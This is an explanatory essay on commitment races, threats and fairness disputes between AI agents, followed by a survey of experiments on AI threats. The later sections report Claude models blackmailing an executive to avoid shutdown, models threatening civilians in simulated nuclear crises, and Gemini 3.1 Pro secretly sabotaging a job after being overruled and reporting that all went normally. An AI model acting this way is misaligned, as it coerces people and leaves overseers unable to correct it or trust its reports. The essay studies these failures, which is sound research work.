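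Repeated offers can also be used to exploit a target. Suppose the target accepts a 90:10 split half the time and, after refusing, accepts nothing worse than an even split. The other side can open with 90:10 and fall back on 50:50, which gives it 70 on average. Samin suggests rejecting the first offer from anyone who bargains like this, explaining the policy, and saying that the next offer will be the last. One of his readers objected that people often have good reasons to return with a better offer, for instance because their alternative fell through. A target that cannot tell a changed situation from a tactic must either accept some exploitation or lose some good deals.

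### When the threatener did not foresee a refusal

Refusing and yielding only with some probability both work by changing what a threatener expects to gain. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, objects that the target does not control what the threatener expects. A threatener may have committed to its threat before it knew anything about this target, assuming that most targets give in. If so, refusing will not deter it, and it will carry out the threat.

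Suppose threateners cannot tell which targets will refuse. A binding threat is worth making if more than a third of targets yield, so refusal deters threats only if threateners believe that more than two thirds of targets refuse. Below that level, more refusal leads to more threats being carried out. If 20 of 100 targets refuse and threateners know this, they will threaten everyone and carry out 20 threats. If 66 refuse, they will carry out 66. If 67 refuse, threats are no longer worth making, so there are none.

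Threateners decide whether to make threats based on how many targets they believe will refuse, not how many actually will. If 90 out of 100 targets refuse but threateners think only half do, they will threaten all 100 and carry out 90 threats. They will regret it, and those who are free to change course will learn from it. But a threatener that has removed its own ability to change course can't act on what it learns, and a single threat on a large enough scale may leave nobody else to learn from.

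Until 67 of the 100 targets refuse, refusing looks like a sacrifice for any one of them, because it loses 100 instead of 10 and threats continue unless its refusal is the 67th. Under functional decision theory, however, targets that run the same decision procedure are in effect making a single choice. If 70 of the targets run the same procedure, they each lose 10 by giving in. If they refuse, their refusals pass the threshold and they lose nothing, provided that threateners understand how they reason.

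DiGiovanni doubts that advanced AIs will be similar enough for this. Two agents might accept the same decision theory and still model the situation differently, notice different evidence about their opponents, or take different shortcuts in their calculations. Unlike the best way of multiplying large numbers, the best way of bargaining depends on whom one bargains with, so capable AIs may not all find the same one. An AI that developed among agents that usually yield would learn that large demands work, while one that developed among stubborn agents would learn the opposite, and both might be highly capable by the time they met.

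He also sees an inconsistency in the usual defence of refusal. The target ignores the threatener's commitment because responding to it would invite exploitation, yet it expects the threatener to respond to the target's policy of refusing. A threatener can reason the same way and resolve to carry out its threats whatever targets do, so that targets learn to yield. A researcher from the Center on Long-Term Risk made the same objection in a comment on Samin's essay, adding that some considerations might favour refusal, such as the possibility that targets will cooperate with one another, while others might favour giving in.

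Two such considerations in the model point in opposite directions. A threatener can always avoid losses by making no threat, while a target has no safe option once it has been threatened, so threateners have a reason to be the ones who adapt. But the target loses twenty times as much as the threatener when a threat is carried out, so a threatener may reasonably guess that the target will give in first.

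Defenders reply that an agent that ignores its opponents is a poor bargainer. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) compares such agents to rocks with ultimatums written on them. It argues that they have no real power, because either they are as stupid as rocks or a more intelligent being made them after committing itself, in which case one should deal with that being. Samin would likewise treat a stone marked "Threat" as he would a person making the threat, since rewarding such stones would bring more of them.

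A policy of refusing threats can deter threateners who are still deciding whether to make one. It gives no protection against a threatener who never considered how the target would respond, because the policy could not have influenced that decision. The target also cannot always distinguish a threat meant to influence it from a danger that would exist anyway, and threateners have a strong incentive to hide the difference. How much this matters depends on how many threateners will commit to their threats while they still know little about their targets. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict. Fair demands are safer than greedy ones because a wider range of opponents will accept them. But he argues that the arguments for refusal do not justify the confidence people place in them.

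### An agent's beliefs before the threat

Soto argues that updateless agents can still come into conflict with one another. An updateless agent does whatever looks best according to its *prior*, the beliefs it held before it learned anything about the case at hand. This might keep it from rushing into a foolish commitment because it failed to think of a contingency, but agents with different priors can still choose policies that clash.

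An updateless threatener and an updateless target can each do exactly what updatelessness recommends and still both lose. Suppose the threatener's prior is that 60 percent of targets yield, so a policy of binding threats looks profitable to it. The target's prior is that threateners foresee its answer 95 percent of the time. On that prior, it would lose 5 on average by refusing and 9.5 by yielding, so it adopts a policy of refusing. When they meet, the threatener carries out its threat and loses 5, and the target loses 100. Both might have been right about agents in general and unlucky in whom they met.

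The two agents could have found out more about each other first, but this has a drawback, which Soto explains with the game of Chicken. A cautious player might plan to see what the other does and be aggressive only if the other is not. But if the other learns of this plan, it will be aggressive, knowing that the cautious player will back down. Letting one's action depend on the opponent's avoids a crash but gives the opponent some control over that action, while ignoring the opponent keeps control but risks a crash.

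An agent also can't avoid this problem by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use. If that decision depends on what it has learned, an opponent can again exploit it, and if it doesn't, the agent is again following its prior. Soto concludes that no rule for choosing which information to respond to works under all beliefs. Deciding to be updateless is itself a commitment, and an agent may make it while its beliefs about others are still crude.

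Yudkowsky replied in a comment on Soto's essay that this misdescribes updatelessness. He argued that an updateless agent has no need to avoid information, because it responds to what it learns in whatever way its earlier self would have wanted. Knowledge could hurt it only if another agent punished it for knowing, and that agent ought to end up worse off for doing so. Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn, and can decide in advance to let certain facts guide them. But he argued that the choice of facts has to depend on the agent's prior, so agents with different priors will choose differently.

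The weak point in Yudkowsky's argument is its last step, that punishing an agent for what it knows should not benefit the punisher. In the example above, the threatener loses against this target, but it expected to gain across all the targets it might meet, and it will if 60 percent of them do yield. Threats fail in general only if most targets would refuse and threateners know this, and DiGiovanni doubted that this condition would hold.

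Some defenders instead argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would surely find a way to coordinate with others of its kind. Soto distinguishes between tasks with a fixed difficulty and tasks that get harder as the other players improve. A sufficiently capable AI will beat a human at the board game Go, but beating a copy of itself stays difficult however good it becomes. He thinks bargaining is more like the second kind of task, because smarter agents are better both at devising reliable agreements and at finding ways to get a little more than their share.

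The comparison with Go may be too pessimistic. Unlike Go players, two bargainers both gain by avoiding a fight, so they will put some of their added ability into working together to avoid one. Soto grants that practical improvements might almost eliminate the problem, although he is not that optimistic. He also notes that always being aggressive is a risky bet on one's prior, and agents that make such bets may not last long. But agents that always adapt may lose their resources to those that exploit them, so it is unclear which kind would survive.

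### Two ideas of a fair share

Most of these policies require an agent to resist unfair demands, which leaves open what counts as unfair. Suppose one AI system could earn 20 alone, another could earn nothing alone, and together they could earn 100. The first calculates its share with the *Shapley value*, a standard formula that averages what a party adds across every order in which the parties could join. It adds 20 if it joins first and 100 if it joins second, so its share is 60 and its partner's is 40. The second system thinks partners should split their earnings equally, 50 each.

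If the first system proposes 60:40, the second thinks the first is asking for 10 more than its fair share, and accepts with a probability just under 5/6. If the second proposes 50:50, the first thinks the second is asking for 50 when the second deserves 40, and accepts with a probability just under 4/5. About one deal in five or six fails, although both systems are honest and want to cooperate. More deals fail when the disagreement is wider. If the first system believed that it deserved 80, it would accept an even split less than 40 percent of the time.

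Each system can also regard the other as the extortionist, and by the definition of a threat each has a case. When the second system says it will reject 60:40, it is announcing that it will give up its own 40 to deprive its partner of the gains from the deal, which it would have no reason to do except to get a better offer. The first system sees this as a threat to destroy a fair deal unless it hands over 10 of its rightful 60, while the second sees itself as only refusing to be cheated. A policy of never yielding to threats cannot settle the dispute, because both systems could follow it faithfully and the deal would fail every time.

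Taxes raise the same difficulty among people. The state says it will punish those who don't pay, mainly to get them to pay, which looks like a threat. Samin calls taxes "somewhat threat-shaped" but doubts that they are unfair, since good governments need the money and provide something valuable in return. Someone who thinks the state takes too much considers this extortion, while the state sees that person as trying to use public services at others' expense. They disagree about the moral baseline, which no decision theory provides.

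An agent could revise its idea of fairness when others keep rejecting its offers, but then a stubborn opponent could train it to accept less and less. Samin therefore thinks an agent dealing with alien minds should probably not revise it, and certainly not in a direction that favours one side. He relies on probabilistic yielding to keep the losses small, which it does when the two sides almost agree and the worst outcome is a lost deal. One of his readers pointed out that the losses in the real world could be almost as bad as if neither side ever gave in, because there are far more things to disagree about than a single sum of money.

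## What is a commitment race, and what does it say about timing?

In a *commitment race*, each agent gains by binding itself before it learns how others have bound themselves, although all of them would do better to learn first. Researchers had discussed versions of the problem since 2009. Kokotajlo tried to state it in general form in *The Commitment Races problem*, while warning that he held his claims weakly.

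His argument concerns the agents he called bullies and cowards, which choose purely by expected consequences, regardless of how their options came about. When two of them play Chicken, the first to throw its steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other then does best to swerve. If one can hurt the other, it can extract concessions by committing to a threat, unless its target has already committed to refusing. If they are dividing a resource, the first to commit can take most of it.

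This advantage can persist when the same agents deal with each other repeatedly. Kokotajlo cites the *folk theorem*, a result in game theory showing that repeated games can sustain many outcomes, because players can punish anyone who departs from the established one. An agent may therefore get its favourite outcome by committing early to punish every departure from it.

So each agent has a reason to commit soon, even though it will then know less about the world and the other agents. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either taking most of a growing pot or passing it on. Both would do better to let the pot grow, but each wants to take it just before the other does. In a commitment race, knowledge grows instead of a pot. If several agents stop learning too early, they may bind themselves to incompatible demands and find out only when none of them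 can back down.

As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. The threat was harmless because toddlers cannot bind themselves to carry out their threats. An AI that could rewrite its own code might make an equally foolish threat just as early in its development, and then have to carry it out.

### What "first" means

Timing in a commitment race depends on the order in which agents learn about each other, which can differ from chronological order. In Kokotajlo's account, each agent learns at its own pace, and its choice at any moment yields to whatever commitments it has learned of by then. Suppose system A commits on Monday to demanding 60 percent of some resource, and system B, which has never heard of A, does the same on Friday. A's commitment could not influence B, so A gained nothing by acting four days earlier. Now suppose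 A instead spends Monday studying B's published design and works out that B will commit on Friday to demanding 60 percent. If A then settles for 40 percent, B has won the race before making its commitment.

An agent can therefore lose its bargaining position by thinking, because working out what a rival will probably do has much the same effect as watching the rival do it. This gives the agent a reason to commit before it has thought very hard. Kokotajlo expects this pressure to be worst in *acausal bargaining*, where agents that never communicate bargain by predicting one another. An agent whose reasoning is open to others in this way cannot bluff. It is uncertain whether such bargaining will ever happen, and he says his concern depends partly on it.

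One defence is to avoid seeing the other side's commitment. In a game of chicken, a driver gains nothing by throwing away the steering wheel if the other driver is blindfolded. But the blindfolded driver has also given up the chance to see and avoid someone who threw the wheel away regardless. Putting on the blindfold is itself a commitment to act on whatever one believed beforehand.

Kokotajlo likens becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. An ordinary commitment covers one matter, such as a demand for 60 percent of a particular resource, whereas an updateless agent responds to every later demand, offer and threat according to the beliefs it held when it became updateless. If it believed then that most agents back down, it may keep pressing its demands long after meeting many that don't. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he had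 no way to bind himself to that resolution.

### How often would both agents commit?

The risk of a fight restrains agents in a commitment race. Suppose two AI systems have 100 to split. If both wait, they get 50 each. If only one binds itself to demand 60, it gets 60 and the other settles for 40. If both bind themselves, they fight, and each loses *L*.

When the other system commits with probability *p*, committing is worth 60(1 − *p*) − *Lp* on average, and waiting is worth 50(1 − *p*) + 40*p*. The two are equal when

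*p* = 10/(50 + *L*).

In the equilibrium where both systems randomise in the same way, each commits with this probability.

| Loss to each if both commit | Chance that each commits | Chance that both commit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4% |
| 100 | 6.7% | 0.44% |
| 1,000 | 0.95% | 0.009% |

Agents that understand the danger of a fight and would suffer from one mostly hold back, which gives the sceptics some support. When each system would lose 100 in a fight, both commit in only one encounter out of 225, and a tenfold increase in that loss makes a fight about fifty times rarer.

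However, *L* includes only losses that the systems care about. Suppose each fight also causes 10,000 units of suffering among outsiders neither system cares about. The formula leaves out this suffering, so raising it to a million would not make either system more cautious. At 10,000 units per fight, the expected suffering per encounter is 400 if the systems lose only the deal, and about 44 if they also lose 100 each. The races most dangerous to third parties are therefore those in which the systems have little to lose, perhaps because they fight through copies they can replace.

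If only one system cares about the victims, the most likely result is probably that the indifferent one commits and the other waits. This is also an equilibrium, and nobody fights, but the system that cares regularly gets 40 instead of 50. Any custom that decided in advance which system may commit would avoid fights in the same way.

The low percentages depend on each system accurately estimating how likely the other is to commit, which may not happen in a race. With *L* at 100, a system that puts the other's chance of committing at 5 percent expects 52 from committing and 49.5 from waiting, so it commits for certain. If both systems make this estimate, they are certain to fight. Larger demands also make commitment more likely. If the systems can demand 90 instead of 60, each commits with probability 40/(50 + *L*), which is 80 percent when they lose only the deal and still 27 percent when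 *L* is 100. The model also omits reputation, and each system chooses only once, with no chance to learn anything along the way.

### Fair-minded agents can clash too

A commitment race can happen without anyone being greedy. In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs think for a while about bargaining and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. But they have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. They might judge fairness by different standard formulas for dividing the gains from a deal, one using the *Nash bargaining solution* and the other the *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution*. When they meet many years later, they are locked into war with each other.

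Suppose two AI systems must agree on how to share 100 hours on a supercomputer, or neither gets any time. The first could use all 100 hours, but the second has only 50 hours of work. Each values every hour it can use equally. If we write each outcome as the first system's useful hours followed by the second's, the possible outcomes fill a region with corners at (0, 0), (0, 50), (50, 50) and (100, 0).

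The Nash solution is the outcome with the largest product of the two gains. Here that is 50 hours each, because moving hours to either side lowers the product from 2,500. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each system the same fraction of the most it could get. Two thirds of 100 is about 67 and two thirds of 50 is about 33, which together use up the 100 hours. So the first system can honestly believe that it deserves 67 hours, and the second that it deserves 50. These claims add up to 117 hours, so each system sees the other as demanding about 17 too many. If each has bound itself to punish unfairness, each will punish the other for what the other regards as self-defence.

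Kokotajlo writes that if an AI with good values ended up in fights like this, we might wish we had built one that cared only about paperclips. A humane AI with a strong sense of justice may be more likely than a selfish one to make such a commitment.

Researchers can test a simpler version of this conflict in the laboratory. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, considered a game in which two players must choose the same concert. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. A player who wants the highest total will choose Bach, and one who wants to help whoever is worse off will choose Stravinsky. A player who wants the highest product of the two payoffs will prefer to toss a coin between the concerts, which gives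 the players 3 and 1.5 on average. These reasonable principles lead to different choices because the game is asymmetric. In a symmetric game, every impartial principle would recommend the coin toss.

In another game in the study, two agents move around a grid collecting coins. The total reward is highest if they always collect the shared coins, but one agent benefits more from these. Under a principle of equality, the other agent could sometimes take a coin for itself. One of the training methods produces agents that cooperate until they detect a departure from the agreed pattern and then punish it. If one such agent has learned to maximise the total reward and its partner has learned to equalise rewards, the first agent mistakes the partner's attempts at fairness for cheating and punishes them.

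Stastny and colleagues found that methods that normally produce cooperation failed when agents could disagree about principles like these. Agents that could switch between several principles cooperated significantly more. But in the concert game, a first player willing to accept either concert will get 2 instead of 4 if the partner insists on Stravinsky. They conclude that there is a basic trade-off between cooperating with many kinds of partner and being hard to exploit.

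### The delay before anyone can check

Agents that want to avoid a clash may still discover it too late. In a research agenda published in April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that an AI may need time to verify what another has done, so two AIs may both lock in a demand for 60 percent of a resource before either knows about the other's demand.

Learning of each other's commitments faster helps less when AIs are racing to commit first. Suppose each AI commits at a random moment within the same hour. If each needs six minutes to learn what the other has done, there is a 19 percent chance that both commit without knowing that the other has. Cutting the delay to 36 seconds lowers that chance to 2 percent. But racing AIs will both commit early in the hour. If both commit within the first 36 seconds, neither will find out in time, even with the shorter delay.

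One remedy is for each AI to commit to demanding 60 percent unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment. The Center warns that an AI may avoid this because a rival could exploit it, just as an aggressive driver exploits Soto's cautious player in Chicken.

In the model above, this brings back the same race. If both AIs promise to revoke clashing demands, they return to 50 each. If only one keeps a way out, it gets 40 and the other gets 60. If neither does, each loses *L*. These are the same payoffs as before, with "unconditional" in place of "committed", so each AI makes an unconditional commitment with the same probability of 10/(50 + *L*). Being able to revoke a commitment is still valuable, especially to an AI that acted on a mistake, but each AI is still tempted to make a commitment it can't revoke.

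### Would capable agents see the trap?

Many readers of this argument respond that no advanced AI would be so stupid. People can already see how such a race would end, so a much more intelligent system should see it too and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo answers that the race determines how much an AI understands when it commits. An AI weighs the advantage of committing early against the value of learning more first, and that advantage leads it to commit much sooner than it should. It may then be less wise than people in some important respect, even if it later becomes far wiser.

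Another hopeful reply is that an AI gullible enough to hurry into a commitment would also fall for other arguments that it must act before it is too late, and so would never become dangerous. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but would not count on it. People who are easily rushed into a purchase can be very good at other things, and the argument for committing first is stronger than most sales pitches, because committing first does give an advantage if the other side is still undecided.

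*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, argues that there is no real hurry. An agent has to commit before it reads the other side's commitment, but it can choose when to read it. It can therefore take as long as it likes to settle on a sensible demand, provided it does not use so much computing power that others can no longer simulate it and check its choice.

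The post also proposed a rule to limit the damage if the demands overlap. Suppose each side commits to taking 51 percent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49 percent, and then destroys another half point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Both sides end up with 47 percent, so 6 percent of the pie is lost. Without the extra punishment, an agent could safely demand 70 percent in the hope of meeting an agent that gives in, and would still keep 49 percent if it met any other.

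This works well for small disagreements, but the losses grow quickly as the demands increase. If both sides demand *D* percent, with *D* above 50, the rule leaves each with 200 − 3*D* percent. If both demand 60 percent, each gets 20 percent, and if both demand two thirds, neither gets anything. In the supercomputer dispute, the systems want about 67 and 50 hours, so they would end up with about 33 and 17 and destroy half the computing time. That is a serious loss, though much better than a war. According to the post, superintelligences should be able to guess each other's demands accurately enough to avoid large overlaps.

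Within days, its author found what he called a potentially fatal flaw. Suppose an agent refuses unfair ultimatums but makes an exception for any opponent that bound itself before it could have known about the exception. This saves the agent from some pointless fights. It also can't encourage ultimatums, because the exception excludes any opponent that could have known about it before binding itself. Sensible agents might therefore all adopt the exception, and opponents that bind themselves early, without knowing about it, would then benefit. One reader replied that agents should suspect that every such opponent was created by someone who foresaw this, and should therefore refuse its ultimatums. The author thought this might be right, but he withdrew the claim that resisting such pressure is easy and now defends his rule mainly as a way to stop small overlaps from turning into disasters.

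A reader of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* proposed that agents respond freely to what they work out for themselves and be updateless only about what they observe. Clear thinking would then never put an agent at a disadvantage, so there would be no pressure to commit before thinking. Soto replied that this works if everyone does it, but that an agent that expects others to respond to their own calculations can still gain by committing early.

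### Time to reconsider

One could change the rules under which agents commit instead of relying on each agent's good sense. *Boomerang protocol to dissolve some commitment races* proposes a shared registry, perhaps run by a blockchain network or an international body, where every commitment stays provisional for a fixed period. Before the period ends, the agent registers a decision to keep or revoke the commitment. It submits only a cryptographic fingerprint of the decision, so others can't learn the decision until the agent publishes the original. The decision may depend on whether another commitment was kept or revoked, but only if that commitment became final earlier.

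The proposal illustrates this with a game of Chicken in which each driver loses 100 in a crash, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 10, and the one who swerves loses 20. Alice commits to going straight one second after the start. Bob makes the same commitment a second later, before learning of hers. Ordinarily they would crash. Under the protocol, each has a minute to reconsider, and both know that Alice's commitment will become final first. Bob can decide to revoke his commitment if Alice keeps hers, but she cannot make her decision depend on his. She therefore keeps her commitment, and Bob revokes his and swerves.

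Another rule allows a better bargain. Bob might offer to stop if Alice does too, and to declare her the braver driver and pay her 1. She would then get 11 instead of 10, and he would lose 1 instead of 20. This works only if he lets her decision depend on whether he later keeps his word.

Under the protocol, the drivers still have a reason to race, because Alice does much better than Bob by being a second faster. But one driver now wins without a crash, which is a large improvement if the crash is what would hurt everyone else.

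One reader objected that Alice would prefer a commitment she could not revoke. Another answered that she loses nothing by using the registry, because her commitment becomes final before Bob's. But Bob has a reason to cheat, since Alice will back down if he can make an irrevocable commitment elsewhere and show it to her while hers is still provisional. The proposal therefore needs participants to penalise commitments made outside the registry, and its author considers persuading everyone to use the system the hardest part. Participants would agree to use it more easily before anyone knew who would be fastest. An agent that changes its own values in private, years before it meets its rivals, might never register anything.

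In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin look for a way to make even private commitments less dangerous. They focus on agents that commit before they have thought of some important possibility. A *closed-minded* updateless agent sticks to its plan when it discovers what it missed. An *open-minded* one works out what it would have believed at the start if it had thought of this possibility, then follows the plan that would have been best given those beliefs.

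In their example, Alice plays Chicken against an opponent that predicts her perfectly and moves first. She loses nothing if the opponent swerves, 1 if she swerves and 10 if they crash. Always going straight looks like her best plan, because a normal opponent would foresee it and swerve. But some opponents go straight whatever she does, and she doesn't think of this until she sees her opponent go straight. A closed-minded Alice would keep to her plan and crash. She should instead swerve if she thinks she ought to have given this possibility more than a one in ten chance at the start. If she settles on one in two, for instance, always going straight has an expected loss of 5, compared with 1 for swerving.

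A normal opponent can foresee this change of mind and exploit it by going straight, which makes Alice worry that it is reckless and swerve. Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot always follow the plan that is best according to its revised beliefs and also be immune to this trick. They recommend following the best plan. In a published discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness*, a reader objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. Macé and colleagues replied that the agent gives up nothing by its own standards, because it is doing what it would have chosen at the outset had it known what to consider.

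In this example, an open mind lowers Alice's payoff by 1 against a calculating opponent and raises it by 9 against a reckless one. Keeping an open mind is therefore worthwhile if reckless opponents are at all common, and more so if crashes hurt bystanders. But an open-minded agent in a race could have a reason to close its mind. Macé and colleagues note that others may find a fixed policy easier to predict, which would make it a more effective commitment.

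### What the race implies about timing

The argument does not imply that the first or fastest AI has an advantage, because what matters is the order of learning. An early AI gains nothing from committing if its future rivals will bind themselves without knowing about it, and it may lose to a later AI whose behaviour it can already predict. The dangerous period is when an AI can bind itself but does not yet understand the agents it will face. The argument does not establish when this period will begin or how long it will last. Developers could shorten it by ensuring that an AI learns about bargaining, and about the different ideas of fairness it may meet, before it gains the power to change its own values or fix its successors' instructions. Whether people should also make commitments before then is a separate question.

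Agents should not put off every commitment, either. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu and Subramanian, 2025), learning agents propose plans for their future actions and choose whether to bind themselves to them. In difficult tasks where their interests partly conflicted, these agents earned more than agents trained with the comparison methods. Being able to make a promise is useful when the other side is present and can respond, but in a commitment race, agents commit before they know who will have to respond.

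Some protective commitments may have to come early. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks giving an AI a harmless extra goal to attract threats arguably works only if the AI gets that goal before making any other commitments about bargaining. Otherwise the AI might choose its demands knowing that threats can no longer hurt it, and rivals who expected this would have less reason to aim their threats at the extra goal. An AI could lose this protection by committing to hard demands too early, or by waiting until its rivals have already decided what to threaten.

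## How do current AI systems make and answer threats?

Current AI systems can already threaten people and one another and then choose whether to follow through, but they have little power to commit themselves in advance. Researchers have mostly studied this by giving language models roles in invented situations, and have learned more about whether models make threats than about whether they carry them out or give in to them.

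### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

The fullest record of AI systems threatening each other comes from a war game in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

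Each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time and had 30 options, from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the opponent's capital and cities. The side that acted more aggressively generally gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. Nuclear moves also carried a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident, which replaced the chosen action with a more extreme one. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

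Payne counted 285 conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that"). After 77 of them, or 27 percent, the opponent de-escalated on the next turn. After the other 208, the opponent stayed at the same level or escalated. This is only a rough measure of whether the threats worked. Some opponents would presumably have de-escalated anyway, but a threat meant to stop an opponent from going further also succeeds if the opponent stays at the same level, and the 77 exclude those cases. The 285 may also include warnings of retaliation that a leader would have wanted to carry out in any case.

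GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats, Claude made 34, and Gemini made ten. GPT-5.2 also played more turns than Claude, about 280 against 190, so it made nearly five times as many threats per turn. It often failed to act on them. In one game, it promised "appropriate measures" if Claude used nuclear weapons, but it only went as far as announcing that it was considering using them itself. Claude used one on the same turn. It had come to see GPT-5.2 as a bluffer and reasoned that this was the moment to break GPT-5.2's resolve. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time at low levels of conflict, but at higher levels it usually went further than it had announced.

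These games offer little support for Schelling's claim that a threatener certain to follow through should seldom have to do so. Opponents de-escalated after 29 percent of Claude's threats and 27 percent of GPT-5.2's, even though Claude followed through much more reliably. Claude made only 34 threats, so a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed. But if the figures are right, Claude's opponents refused about as often as GPT-5.2's did, and Claude was more likely to carry out its threat when they refused.

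GPT-5.2's habit of bluffing also depended on whether the game had a deadline. Nine of the games had none except a limit of 40 turns. In the other twelve, the player with more territory at a fixed deadline of 12 to 20 turns won. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. In one game with a deadline, Gemini concluded that GPT-5.2 was bluffing again, and GPT-5.2 ordered several nuclear strikes on military targets, which an accident then turned into all-out nuclear war.

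All-out war occurred three times in the tournament. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases were accidents that followed less extreme choices by GPT-5.2. An agent that had watched GPT-5.2 only in the games without deadlines would have learned that it could safely ignore the model's threats. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, some of which described a threat to the nation's survival, so the deadlines may not fully explain the difference.

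Some of the threats were against civilians. In most of its games, Claude escalated to targeting major cities and demanding surrender, though it never launched the attack. Gemini once threatened a full nuclear strike on its opponent's population centres, adding that "we either win together or perish together", but did not carry it out. Although Claude chose its threat from a list of options, both models were willing to threaten civilians when it seemed likely to work.

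### Why nobody gave in

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them. The most accommodating move the models chose was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which made up about 7 percent of choices. Even when a model used nuclear weapons, its opponent de-escalated in only 4 of 28 cases.

Payne suggests that training may have made models unable to give in, or that they see any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the game gave a player who took it seriously good reason not to concede. A side that conceded would usually lose territory, and territory decided the winner. The instructions also warned the models that if they backed down, they would lose their allies, their global standing or their government.

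The refusals therefore show how easily a situation can make refusal seem right to both sides, not that language models are stubborn in general. Each model acted to protect its credibility and treated the other's attempt to do the same as a reason to escalate. In other experiments, models have given in even to pointless threats.

### Blackmail to avoid being replaced

The best-known threats by AI systems come from experiments that Anthropic ran in 2025. The company gave a model access to the email of a fictional business, which showed that an executive called Kyle was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. The model could accept the shutdown, object openly, or threaten to expose the affair unless Kyle changed his mind. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96 percent of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, which describes how the company later tried to train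 this behaviour away. The Jerusalem Post reported that models from other developers showed similar misconduct, and that it was most likely when a model faced replacement or a conflict between its goals.

A model that resorted to blackmail might reason that its job was to serve American interests, that it could not do so once it was gone, and that the affair was its most effective leverage. It might call this "an ethical gray area". Such a message fits the definition of a threat well, since the model had no other reason to reveal the affair. But the test measured only whether the model made the threat. Kyle never had a chance to refuse, so the results do not show whether the model would have carried it out.

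Small changes to the instructions can make a large difference. *From 8B to Frontier* describes runs of the blackmail scenario on 22 models in 2026, in which a model's standing instructions strongly affected how often it resorted to blackmail. Larger models were not always more cunning. A model with 12 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) impersonated another employee and wrote a message that alluded to the affair and named Kyle's wife, but never stated a threat. A model with 70 billion parameters stated its threat explicitly. Monitoring for explicit threats would have caught the larger model but might have missed the smaller one.

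### Training models not to blackmail

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., May 2026) gave a technical account of why Claude 4 models had behaved this way. Most of their safety training had consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools to act with. When a model was in an unfamiliar situation where it could act, it seemed to treat the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and do what it predicted an AI in that story would do. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

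The researchers then compared several kinds of training on Claude Sonnet 4. Their main measure was the model's average rate of misbehaviour in three fictional dilemmas, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The score that fell to about zero therefore covers all three, not just blackmail. Amounts of training text below are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

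| Additional training | Amount of text | Average misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples, with reasoning about ethics | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of such examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the most encouraging. In those examples a person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, so the model could not have copied the right answers to the test from them. It seems to have learned something about why blackmail is wrong and applied it to its own conduct. Without the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate rose to 19 percent.

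The clearest figure for blackmail alone comes from a different method, in which training on documents about those principles, together with stories about AIs that behave well, cut the rate from 65 to 19 percent.

Anthropic also states that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail entirely on the test. That is a great improvement on 96 percent, but a perfect score is less informative for some of these models than for others. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on situations much like the test. After this training, Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Newer models' training data may also include accounts of the scenario, which became famous in 2025. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by using models whose initial training ended before Anthropic published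 the scenario.

Even the best of these results concern only threats by an AI against the people in charge of it. After the advice training, a model said it refused because the company had the right to shut it down and coercing someone to preserve itself would be a betrayal. That reasoning might not stop it from threatening a rival company's AI if its own user asked it to. It is also unclear whether the training would last through later changes to the model.

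### Other ways to get one's way

A follow-up study, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), looked for new kinds of misconduct in models from six developers. It described four failures, none of which is a threat: secretly changing code, helping with fraud, mislabelling transcripts, and coaching people to disclose confidential information.

In one scenario, an AI company planned to remove a model's internal representations of its own thoughts. Gemini 3.1 Pro, working as the company's research agent, had objected and lost the argument. It reasoned that the team would restart the job if it cancelled it openly, so it replaced a crucial data file with zeros and reported that everything had gone normally. Across 20 runs, it secretly sabotaged the work in 11 and openly intervened in eight. Ten of the other models never secretly sabotaged the work in a combined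 200 runs, though most of them sometimes intervened openly without permission.

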